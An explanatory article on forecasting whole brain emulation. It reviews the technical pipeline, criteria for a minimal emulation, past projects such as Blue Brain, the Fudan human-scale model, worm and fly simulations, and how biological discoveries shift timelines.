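# Forecasting when a brain can be run as software, and why breakthroughs are hard to time

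## What has to exist before a brain can run as software?

Whole brain emulation is the proposed copying of a brain into software. The copy would be a computer model that reproduces the brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet built one for any animal. The idea has long appeared in science fiction as "uploading". Engineering work on it is more recent and usually starts from *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They propose scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, then building a model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

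People have been predicting when a brain will run as software for several decades. They have been predicting human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people by any method, for even longer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to plan for because its goal seemed well defined, whereas nobody in artificial intelligence had a clear measure of how much work remained.

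Brains work through neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. Many neurons signal with spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Whether a neuron spikes depends on the signals it has recently received through its synapses, some of which excite it while others inhibit it. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with use, and neuroscientists generally think this capacity for change, called plasticity, underlies learning. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, the fruit fly about 140,000, the mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion, so each count is at least several hundred times the one before.

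### From a living animal to a running model

Researchers first record neurons' activity in a live animal, because a later step destroys the brain. Electrodes detect single spikes but reach at most a few thousand cells. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to carry a protein that glows when they are active, then film them through a microscope. This has captured about a million neurons in a mouse, though usually at frame rates too slow to separate one spike from the next. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once. The best figures were about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), attributes the worm's low figure to its wriggling, which swings the head nearly twice its own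 width every second.

After the animal dies, the tissue has to keep its shape. Chemical fixatives hold it in place, a diamond knife cuts it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an electron microscope photographs each one. Anything that was in motion is lost. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, expect one of the better methods to leave proteins and lipids where they were, but it halts all activity and lets the electrochemical gradients dissipate. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), most people who preserve brains in the hope of later revival want to keep as much molecular structure as possible, since nobody can yet say which molecules an emulation will need.

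Next, software follows each neuron from section to section and assembles the pieces in three dimensions. It mistakenly splits some neurons into several and merges others into one, and people must correct these mistakes, which is called proofreading. According to Schons, proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

The resulting connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but not how strong each connection is, what chemical it uses, or how readily each cell fires. The shape of a synapse provides some of this information, since synapses with a thick dense patch on the receiving side mostly excite and those with a thin one mostly inhibit. But Sandberg and Bostrom also describe "silent" synapses, which lack a receptor that active ones have but look the same under the electron microscope. Researchers have to infer what the images don't show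 from the recordings, by adjusting each model neuron until it behaves as the real one did. Even a model that matches the recordings may have the wrong settings, because different combinations of ion channels (the pores that carry a neuron's currents) can produce the same activity. Schons estimates that a single digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of these adjustable numbers.

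Running the model is conceptually the simplest step. The computer repeatedly updates the state of every neuron by local rules and passes the signals on. Sandberg and Bostrom think this requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. It does require a lot of memory and fast communication between processors. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body and an environment for it to act in, because a brain's inputs come from the senses and its outputs mostly go to muscles.

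Finally, researchers have to check the model against the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues would compare it with recordings that weren't used to fit it, with the animal's behaviour, and with the effects of switching chosen neurons on or off. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a neater test for an insect or a snail, which is to train the animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation still shows the trained response. If the model fails at this stage, researchers have to go back to imaging.

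### Simulation and emulation

A model can pass some of these tests without being an emulation. The roadmap distinguishes emulation from simulation by what happens inside the model, although in ordinary speech "simulation" covers any computer model of brain activity. Suppose a system has an internal state *x*, which changes with its inputs *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and produces outputs *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model with its own state *X* and rule *F* simulates the system if, when started in nearly the same condition and fed the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the model produces its outputs by the same process as the original.

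No model of a brain would meet this definition if it were applied strictly. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that a tiny initial difference between the model and the original can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's history is then one that the original might have had.

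Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model may catch the writer's style and opinions very well. Ask it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, and it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary simply holds too little information to fix the state of the brain that wrote it. (People invent memories too, of course. But a good emulation would invent the ones its original would have invented.)

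To count as a "minimal brain emulation" in the summary that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) published as *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a model must meet all of these conditions:

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, down to the synapses, constrains it;
- it represents a diversity of cell types;
- its units are at least point neurons, which treat a whole neuron as one unit and ignore its shape and branches;
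- it runs at the timescale of spikes.

This is a minimum requirement, and a model could meet it and still be a poor likeness of a brain. The definition of "whole brain" also differs slightly between the full report, which requires 90% of the neurons, and the summary, which requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. More seriously, the list omits plasticity. Schons, who led the project, includes it in his own list of what any viable emulation must have, along with hormones and some non-neuronal cells, though he concedes that no official list exists.

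### How fine must the copy be?

Much of this disagreement is about the level of detail needed. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala brought to the workshop. From level 4 on, each level adds detail to the one before it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Functional modules, or whole brain regions and the links between them |
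| 3 | Groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons and changing synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites |
| 7–9 | Proteins, gene expression, protein complexes and their places in the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions |

A high-level model of the brain needs little computing but requires a deep understanding of what brain regions do, which nobody has. The physics is well understood at the most detailed levels, but the computing needed grows with the detail and may become impossible.

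A middle level of detail would be sufficient if brains had scale separation at that level, meaning that what happens at larger scales can be predicted without modelling everything at smaller ones. Computers have scale separation, so one can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its transistors. Lasers have it too, but turbulent fluids do not, because their large eddies cannot be predicted without following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack scale separation at every practicable level.

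Argument alone does not settle whether an emulation can leave out detail below some level. Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses, so small causes sometimes have large effects, but there could still be a cut-off somewhere below the neuron. Research in Estonia's *biological computation* (2026) presents a less hopeful view, that the brain's scales may be coupled "without clean interfaces". Its subject is synthetic consciousness, which is harder to reproduce than behaviour, but such coupling would also be a problem for emulation. Researchers can test this by modelling a small piece of nervous system at one level of detail, comparing the model with the original, and adding detail if it fails. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question strictly empirical and want it answered first in worms, flies and young fish, where researchers can measure most of what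 might matter.

An informal poll at the 2007 workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that a higher-level model would do, and two suspected that parts of levels 8 and 9 would be necessary, at least at first. This is weak evidence, because the roadmap names only thirteen participants and some of them came from computing and nanotechnology. A much larger survey did not find more agreement. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists how brains store long-term memories, and 70.5% agreed that they are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections and not in molecular detail. But a majority also thought that reading a memory out of a preserved brain would require identifying and locating at least some of its individual biomolecules. These answers can be reconciled, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptors,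 but this implies that a wiring diagram is not enough.

The workshop's figure for scanning has the same problem. The consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less and a microscope needs several points across a fibre to follow it. Images at that resolution show the shapes of cells, but mostly not the ion channels and chemical concentrations that levels 5 and 6 also involve. The resolution is therefore enough for those levels only if researchers can infer the chemistry from the anatomy or obtain it some other way.

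A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has a volume of 1.2 × 10²⁴ cubic nanometres. Dividing it into voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, or 1,250 cubic nanometres each, gives 9.6 × 10²⁰, or about 10²¹ voxels. The roadmap gives 1.4 × 10²¹ in one place and 1.1 × 10²¹ in another. The larger figure implies a brain of 1,750 cubic centimetres, which is above the adult range of 1,000 to 1,500 that Zanichelli and colleagues give, while the smaller implies 1,375, which is within it. This difference matters far less than the choice of voxel size, since halving the voxel in each direction multiplies the count by eight. In 2008, one electron beam could image a million voxels a second. At that rate, 10²¹ voxels would take some 30 million years, so any plan to scan a human brain needs a very large number of beams.

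### Which event is the date for?

Someone who predicts brain emulation by a certain year may mean any of several levels of achievement. Sandberg and Bostrom's list starts with a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them, none of which counts as an emulation. The next level is a model that shows the basic activity of a brain of its kind, such as the patterns of sleep and waking. A species-generic emulation has the full range of behaviour and learning of, say, a human being, but does not reproduce a particular person. An individual emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. They list three further levels (filling a person's social role, having a mind, being the same person) and leave them mostly to philosophers.

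Emulating a particular individual requires much more than building a generic emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many animals to get enough. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists they surveyed whether an emulation with an individual's long-term memories could, even in theory, be built from its preserved brain and recordings from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance, which rose to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. But nobody expects to have recordings of every neuron in a living mammal soon. A "digital twin" of the brain requires still more. According to *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, from The Brighter Side of News, the model must represent one living person and keep changing as new measurements of that person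 arrive.

How long a model must match the brain also matters, because a model with fixed synapses might reproduce a few seconds of activity very accurately but never learn anything. Zanichelli and colleagues grade learning by whether it extends over seconds, days or years. A forecast that doesn't specify one of these timescales could be right for one and wrong for another.

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence may depend even more on wording. An older definition, one of several listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), requires machines to do most human professions at the level of a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) requires them to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) requires them to do every task better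 and more cheaply than human workers, and asks separately about the full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for any occupation. Although occupations are made of tasks, researchers gave very different dates for these two questions. When *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) repeated them, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines managing every task by 2047, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives 2116 as the corresponding year for full automation. The forecasts are three years old, but the change of wording moved the date by 69 years.

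None of these definitions mentions brains. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out that a machine may reach human level by means quite unlike ours, and that one organised along human lines may fall well short of it. Schons compares today's language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers. The possibility that a brain-like machine falls short gets less attention. Schons expects a human-scale brain model to need about as much computing as a large data centre holds. An emulated clerk that needed a whole data centre would not do the work more cheaply than a human clerk.

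## What have attempts to simulate whole brains promised and delivered?

Nobody has yet met the minimum standard for a brain emulation in any species, but several teams have promised one and at least one company has announced one. Comparing the promises with the results suggests how well people in this field judge their own progress. The largest projects fell far short. Most had enough computing power to run a very big model but too few measurements to determine what it should contain.

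### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. He began with a single cortical column, a small cylinder of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, and modelled it on an IBM supercomputer, including the neurons' ion channels. The model was running when Lehrer (2008) reported on the project in *Out of the Blue*. "Now we just have to scale it up," Markram told him, and predicted that the computer would be talking in ten years.

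In *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) repeated the forecast at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford. He opened by saying the mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He closed by saying he hoped the audience now believed "that it is not impossible to build a brain", and added, "We can do it within 10 years." He said that if the project succeeded, it would send TED a hologram in ten years to talk to the audience.

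Press coverage made Markram's promise slightly more specific. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that he promised "a human brain" in ten years, though he did not use the word "human" in that part of the talk. The reading is still fair, given how he had described the mission and that the hologram was supposed to talk. Of the achievements Sandberg and Bostrom list, a talking hologram is closest to a species-generic human emulation, since Markram did not promise to copy any particular person.

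His date depended on computing power. He told the audience that simulating the cortex takes only a handful of equations, but also a very big computer, because each neuron needs about as much calculation as one laptop can do. Going from a column of 10,000 neurons to a brain of 86 billion multiplies the work by more than eight million, or about 23 doublings. To fit these into ten years, the project's computing power would have had to double roughly every five months. A large enough budget could have bought some of those doublings, but not a wiring diagram of a human brain, because none existed.

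Markram got his budget on 23 January 2013, when the European Commission awarded about a billion euros to his ten-year Human Brain Project. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that many neuroscientists were "in an uproar" over it. According to World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), the official aim was to understand the human brain by simulating it, in the hope that this would help with diseases such as Alzheimer's. The article also quotes two researchers who called the plan "crazy" and "crap".

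In July 2014, European neuroscientists published an open letter criticizing the project's science and management. The letter soon had more than 800 signatures, and Markram later lost his position in the executive leadership, Scientific American reported. By then, a mediation committee had largely sided with the critics, according to Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures*.

### What the two projects left behind

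In 2015, ten years after Blue Brain began, Markram's team published a digital reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons from rat cortex. It was far more detailed than any earlier model of its size, but a human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons, and four years remained to meet the 2009 promise.

Blue Brain's most significant recent model is much larger. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the neurons in a rat's brain. To build it, the team placed cell bodies of 60 types at the densities anatomists had measured, and gave each cell a branching shape copied from a real neuron. They adjusted the ion channels until each model cell fired as cells do in laboratory recordings. They then let synapses form wherever two cells' branches came close enough, and removed most of them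 to match the density found in experiments.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that neurons connect mainly where their branches happen to pass near each other. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result is only "realistically connected in the statistical sense". The team recreated five laboratory experiments in the model but used two of them to calibrate it, so only three could serve as independent tests. Some of the tests also used whisker stimulation or visual patterns, although the modeled part of the cortex mainly handles other input.

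The Human Brain Project changed its aims before it ended in 2023. Its main product was EBRAINS, a collection of software and brain-imaging data that scientists can use to run their own simulations. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Viktor Jirsa, a board member, says "we have all the tools in hand to build a real digital brain twin". Frégnac says in the same article, "I see bits of the brain".

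Jirsa's case about the tools is reasonable. The project supported NEST, a program that simulates networks of spiking neurons, and SpiNNaker, hardware built for the same purpose. It also supported The Virtual Brain, which models whole regions by their average activity and has gone into a large clinical trial. Blue Brain, which closed at the end of 2024, released its simulation software and part of its cortex model, and its methods shaped later models of the mouse. Yong (2019) reports in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* that the critics accepted simulating parts of the brain in principle, but wanted actual research questions to drive the work.

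Yong also asked Markram about the missed deadline. Markram replied that he had never intended the simulation to do much of anything, and that it was meant to be a test bed where scientists could try out ideas without experimenting on animals. This is partly fair, since he did give replacing animal experiments as one of his reasons in the 2009 talk, but it is hard to reconcile with the hologram. Yong also reports a further objection from the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, that researchers would already need very advanced ideas about the brain to build a test bed for those ideas.

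*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) concludes that the effort produced useful tools and data, although several goals "proved harder to reach than expected". This assessment is generous, since Markram missed his target by four orders of magnitude in the number of neurons alone, and many of his colleagues had expected him to miss it.

### Why the number of neurons misleads

In November 2009, four months after the TED talk, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain. The model had 1.6 billion neurons and won the Gordon Bell prize for high-performance computing. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technical officer, calling the claim a "hoax" and a "scam". The dispute was about a legitimate question: what has been simulated when a model has the right number of neurons but most of its other details are guesses?

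Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have simulated as many neurons as the human brain contains. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The speed people usually quote, 1/120 of real time, is the slowest result. According to Schons, the run covered about five minutes of brain time.

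The model's wiring came from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, a co-author of the paper. The scans divided his brain into cubes three millimetres on a side, and an average cube of cortex holds about 830,000 of the model's neurons. Diffusion imaging, which tracks water moving along bundles of nerve fibres, estimated how strongly each pair of cubes is connected, but not in which direction. The software then connected individual neurons at random to fit those estimates, so there may be no synapse in the model that matches one in Feng's brain.

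The simulation also has too few synapses. Its 47.8 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons work out to about 560 synapses per neuron. Schons rounds this to 600 and estimates that real neurons have five to ten times as many. Lu and colleagues set the average at 1,000 inputs for a neuron in the cortex and 100 for one in the cerebellum, where most of the brain's neurons are. These settings give only about 24 trillion connections, almost exactly half the published total. Perhaps the team counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor. If so, the average simulated neuron has fewer than 300 connections.

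The model's high correlations with a real brain are weaker evidence than they appear. The team fitted only a 200-million-neuron network to Feng's brain scans, then drew the settings of the 86-billion-neuron model from the result. For the brain at rest, the fitted model's signals correlated with the real ones at 0.93, but the team had adjusted the model to follow those same signals. A picture-viewing task was a better test, because the team fitted only one visual region and let activity spread from there. The correlation was 0.98 in that region and averaged 0.53 across the brain.

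The model also predicted how pleasant the subject would find each of 30 pictures, with a correlation of 0.575 between predicted and actual ratings. However, its visual input came from recordings of the subject's own brain activity while viewing those pictures. The scans measure slow changes in blood oxygen, averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so they can hardly show whether any single simulated neuron behaves correctly. Lu and colleagues report that the small network and much larger ones produce highly consistent signals. This supports the method, but it also means that the other 85.8 billion neurons added little that the test could detect.

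The team lists what the model leaves out, including learning and the delays between neurons. It fails the minimum standard for an emulation at the second condition, an accurate connectome. It is impressive as computing, and Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report a useful engineering result in *Digital Twin Brain*: moving spikes between processors and reading memory limited the speed more than the calculations did. They wrote the paper as an entry for the Gordon Bell prize, which IBM's cat simulation had won. A computing prize gives teams much more reason to build bigger models than to wait for better data.

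### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

Size can't be the main difficulty in emulating a brain, or somebody would have emulated the worm *C. elegans* long ago. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand, and a home computer can now easily run a model with so few cells. Sceptics about brain emulation often raise this point.

Part of the answer is that the diagram shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) but, like other connectomes, does not show how strong they are. White's team also assembled it from several animals, and later work found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. Most of the worm's neurons probably signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so a model has to get the size of each response right as well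 as its timing. The worm also uses a lot of chemical signalling that bypasses the wiring.

Measuring these properties directly is slow because a researcher has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still and record from one cell or a few at a time. Researchers have measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels this way, so modellers fill in the rest from related channels in other species.

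The alternative is to record many neurons at once and infer the connection strengths from their activity, but even the best recordings cover only about half the neurons, in a worm held still. Schons puts the share at less than a third when the worm can move. That may be too low, because Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings from about 60 freely moving worms that covered roughly 150 neurons in the head, which would be half. Those recordings also miss fast activity because they capture only 1.7 frames a second.

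OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, joins a model of a worm's neurons to a simulated body, and the body crawls. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send signals to the muscles but get no feedback about how the body is moving. The simulated worm does not find food by smell, seek its preferred temperature or learn.

BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, simulates a worm that senses a chemical in its surroundings and zigzags towards it, driving 96 muscles. Its movement changes what it senses next. The team modelled 136 neurons in fine detail and checked five of them against electrical recordings from real cells. They then used a computer search to find synapse strengths that would reproduce the patterns of activity seen in living worms. When they removed the synapses or the gap junctions, the worm's forward movement broke down, so the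 wiring matters. But the model covers less than half of the nervous system and performs only one behaviour. The team also chose the synapse strengths to match that activity, and other strengths might work equally well.

A third approach ignores the wiring. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary machine-learning models on neural recordings from 284 worms, and the models could predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 steps, or 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from how quickly the errors shrank with more data, that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

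Schons thinks the worm is a poor guide to what will happen with larger animals, because it is unusually hard to film and few people have had the money to try. Both points are true, and no large institute has ever taken on the worm as a whole. But poor recordings can't be the full explanation. By Schons's own count, researchers have recorded about 50% of the worm's neurons at once and only about 1% of the fruit fly's, yet the fly has the better-tested model.

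### How a spike crosses the fly's brain

Fly simulations are ahead partly because the fly's brain happens to be easier to simulate. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring accounts for much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. The fly's internal compass, for instance, is a physical ring of neurons, and activity moves around it as the fly turns. Most fly neurons also spike, which suits simple models. Geneticists can switch single types of neuron on or off in a living fly, so predictions about a particular cell are easy to check.

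Modellers had no complete connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fly's brain until FlyWire in 2024. It maps the brain of one female, and proofreading it took 33 person-years.

Published counts of the neurons in this brain range from 125,000 to 139,255, although all of them refer to the same fly. The highest comes from the finished map. Philip Shiu and colleagues built their model from an earlier version of the map, when proofreaders had finished about 127,400 neurons. The figure of "over 125,000" given for a later version of the model is presumably that number rounded down. The model therefore includes about 91% of the neurons, which just meets the looser of Zanichelli and colleagues' two thresholds for a whole brain, but not the stricter.

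Shiu's model, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, is about as simple as a spiking model can be. Every neuron has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting value. When neuron *j* spikes, the voltage of each neuron *i* that it connects to shifts, after a short delay, by an amount proportional to

*w*ᵢⱼ = *W* × *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, counted as positive if *j* excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. *W* is a single constant for the whole brain. If enough excitation arrives before it leaks away, neuron *i* reaches its threshold, fires, resets and passes the signal on. All the neurons have the same threshold, delay and leak rate. The synapse counts come from the map, and the signs come from software that predicts which transmitter each neuron uses.

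The team had to fit only *W*. They made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second and adjusted *W* until a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then kept *W* fixed and activated other neurons, including those that detect water, bitter tastes and touch on the antennae, to see which cells responded.

The researchers tested the simulation's predictions in living flies. They watched whether the predicted neurons became active, silenced a neuron to see whether a behaviour stopped, or switched it on with light to see whether the behaviour began. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. One confirmed prediction, that taste neurons carrying the receptor Ir94e suppress feeding, was new to science.

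This is the best result yet from a model of a whole brain, and it is remarkable that a model built from a wiring diagram and one adjustable number does so well. But the 91% score doesn't measure how closely the model matches a whole fly. It covers mainly two circuits, for feeding and for grooming the antennae, which researchers chose because they already understood them well, and *W* was fitted on the feeding circuit. Shiu is also a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which gives the score, though the experiments are public.

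Most of the model's brain is silent most of the time. Schons writes that the researchers silenced it so that it would not interfere with feeding. More exactly, every neuron has a resting rate of zero and fires only if the researchers drive it or a signal reaches it. Many real neurons fire without any stimulus. Inhibition has no visible effect on a neuron that is already silent, so the model cannot show a behaviour that starts when inhibition is lifted. In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the fly's brain in which all the neurons were active at their natural levels.

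The model also omits gap junctions, treats dopamine and serotonin as purely excitatory, and does not learn. Its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit their targets, so it also lacks the diversity of cell types that a minimal emulation requires.

### What moves the virtual fly?

Shiu's model has no body, so it can show that the neuron for extending the proboscis would fire, but it can't simulate the movement. In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body and obtained several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the code for the brain was public and based on Shiu's paper, but that Eon had not published the new part, the link between the brain and the body.

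That link matters a great deal because FlyWire covers only the brain, and the neurons that coordinate a fly's legs are in the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of our spinal cord. A model built only from the brain might produce a command to walk or turn, but something else has to convert that command into the movements of six jointed legs. If Eon wrote or trained a controller to do that, the simulated fly's gait would come from the controller, however accurate the brain model was. Viewers can't tell from a video how much the brain model and the controller each contribute.

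A virtual fly can move well with no model of a fly brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to make a detailed simulated body walk and fly, using imitation of real flies and trial and error. Some models are hybrids of this approach and Shiu's. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took the connections in the fly's visual system from anatomical maps, then trained the connection strengths and time constants until the network could detect motion in film clips. Its cells responded much as the real ones do, and this depended heavily on having the right wiring.

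| Model | What comes from the wiring | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu's brain model | Connections and synapse counts | Predicted signs, one fitted constant, identical settings for every neuron |
| Lappalainen's visual system | Connections and synapse counts | Strengths and time constants, trained on a motion task |
| Eon's embodied fly | Shiu's brain model | A body and an unpublished link to it |
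| Vaxenburg's walking and flying fly | Nothing | A trained artificial network |

The missing piece of anatomy is now available. On 3 September 2026 Google announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, made with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports more than 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the nerve cord. The map covers more of the animal than the FlyWire map of a female, so its higher total does not mean that males have bigger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed a proofread version a year earlier, and the September release was version 1.0.

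Within days, programmers shared demonstrations of the connectome playing *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, and of a virtual fly playing the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to the muscles. Some train a flexible controller on top of the connectome. Others adjust the connectome itself by backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, until it plays the game. With enough training, a network of that size can learn to do many things that no fly does, and Mineault says that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

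He doesn't mind the fun and thinks some real science may come of it, but he objects to people who believe that somebody has uploaded a fly. He thinks getting an intact connectome to sense, decide and move in a closed loop is still a research problem, although the nerve cord makes it much more approachable. The person who made the *Beat Saber* demonstration does not dispute this criticism. He says that he overtrained the fly on a single song and that it cannot play any others.

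## How do discoveries in biology move the date?

Every brain simulation so far leaves out details that its makers could not measure or hoped would not matter. Biologists sometimes discover that an omitted detail does matter, which can give researchers something new to measure or the computer more to calculate. Occasionally, a discovery shows that a model can safely omit a detail. A discovery's effect on the date depends on the bottleneck, which is the requirement researchers meet last.

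Suppose biologists discover that a neuron needs 100 times as much computing as modellers had assumed. A project with a fixed budget then has to wait until computing is 100 times cheaper, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings of price-performance (the amount of computing that a dollar buys). If price-performance doubles every two years, the wait is about 13 years. But the project is delayed by the full 13 years only if computing was already the last requirement to be met. If the computers would have been ready in 2040 and the necessary recordings of living brains in 2060, the discovery delays the computers to 2053 but does not delay the project. A discovery that multiplied the computing by 10,000 would delay the computers by about 27 years, to 2067, and the project by about seven.

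Measurements are harder to catch up on. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neural recordings improved about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, counting both the number of neurons and the readings per second. If a finding required 100 times as much recording, reaching that level would take about 17 more years at that pace. The date would probably slip by the full delay, because they consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit on today's models than the hardware.

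The same rule works in reverse. Permission to drop a detail brings the date forward only if that detail was holding the project up.

### Synapses that do nothing

Many models use the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. Silent synapses are one reason to doubt this. Most excitatory synapses in a mammal's brain release glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors let current in at once, but magnesium ions plug NMDA receptors until something else has excited the neuron. *Activation of silent synapses driven by emerging technologies*, a 2026 review, explains that a synapse with only NMDA receptors therefore produces no detectable response in a resting cell. Other silent synapses have AMPA receptors but release too little glutamate. Rapid stimulation can turn silent synapses into working ones, so an emulation that learns can't simply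 delete them.

Adult brains have more silent synapses than neuroscientists used to think. *Silent synapses in pain-related anterior cingulate cortex* describes 2022 experiments by Vardalaki and colleagues on filopodia, thin protrusions on a neuron's branches that lack the rounded head of an ordinary synaptic spine. In the adult visual cortex, filopodia had NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors, and electrical recordings confirmed that they were silent. *Learning with filopodia and spines* puts filopodia at up to 30% of all protrusions on neurons' branches. A model that counted each one as a working connection could badly overestimate how much excitation a neuron receives.

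The discovery also helps modellers, because they can recognize a filopodium by its shape under a microscope. This makes silent synapses less of a problem than they seemed in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom described them as looking just like active ones. Some of the problem remains because other silent synapses may have ordinary shapes, and some filopodia start to look like spines within minutes of a stimulus that strengthens them.

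Modelling silent synapses adds little computing, perhaps one more number per synapse. It also requires measuring receptors, and electron microscopes capture very little about molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues point to expansion microscopy as an alternative, in which researchers swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses and use labels to mark chosen proteins. Silent synapses will delay emulation only if labelling receptors across a whole brain takes longer than every other step.

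Some synapses in the fly look normal but seem to have no effect. Neurons in the fly's ear connect to the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers escape, through both chemical synapses and gap junctions. *Shaking-B misexpression increases the formation of gap junctions but not chemical synapses* cites earlier experiments in which blocking the chemical synapses had no apparent effect on the currents in the giant fibre or its response to sound, so the gap junctions presumably carry the signal. Shiu's fly model includes chemical synapses and omits gap junctions, so it might correctly predict that sound excites the giant fibre, but for the wrong reason.

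### How much computing does one neuron need?

Point neurons leave out dendrites, the long branches on which real neurons receive most of their inputs. These branches may compute some things on their own. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, and found an unusual electrical spike in the dendrites. The spike was largest when the input just reached the threshold, and shrank as the input grew. In a computer model, a dendrite with such spikes could respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A single point neuron can't do that, because a second excitatory input only pushes it further over its threshold.

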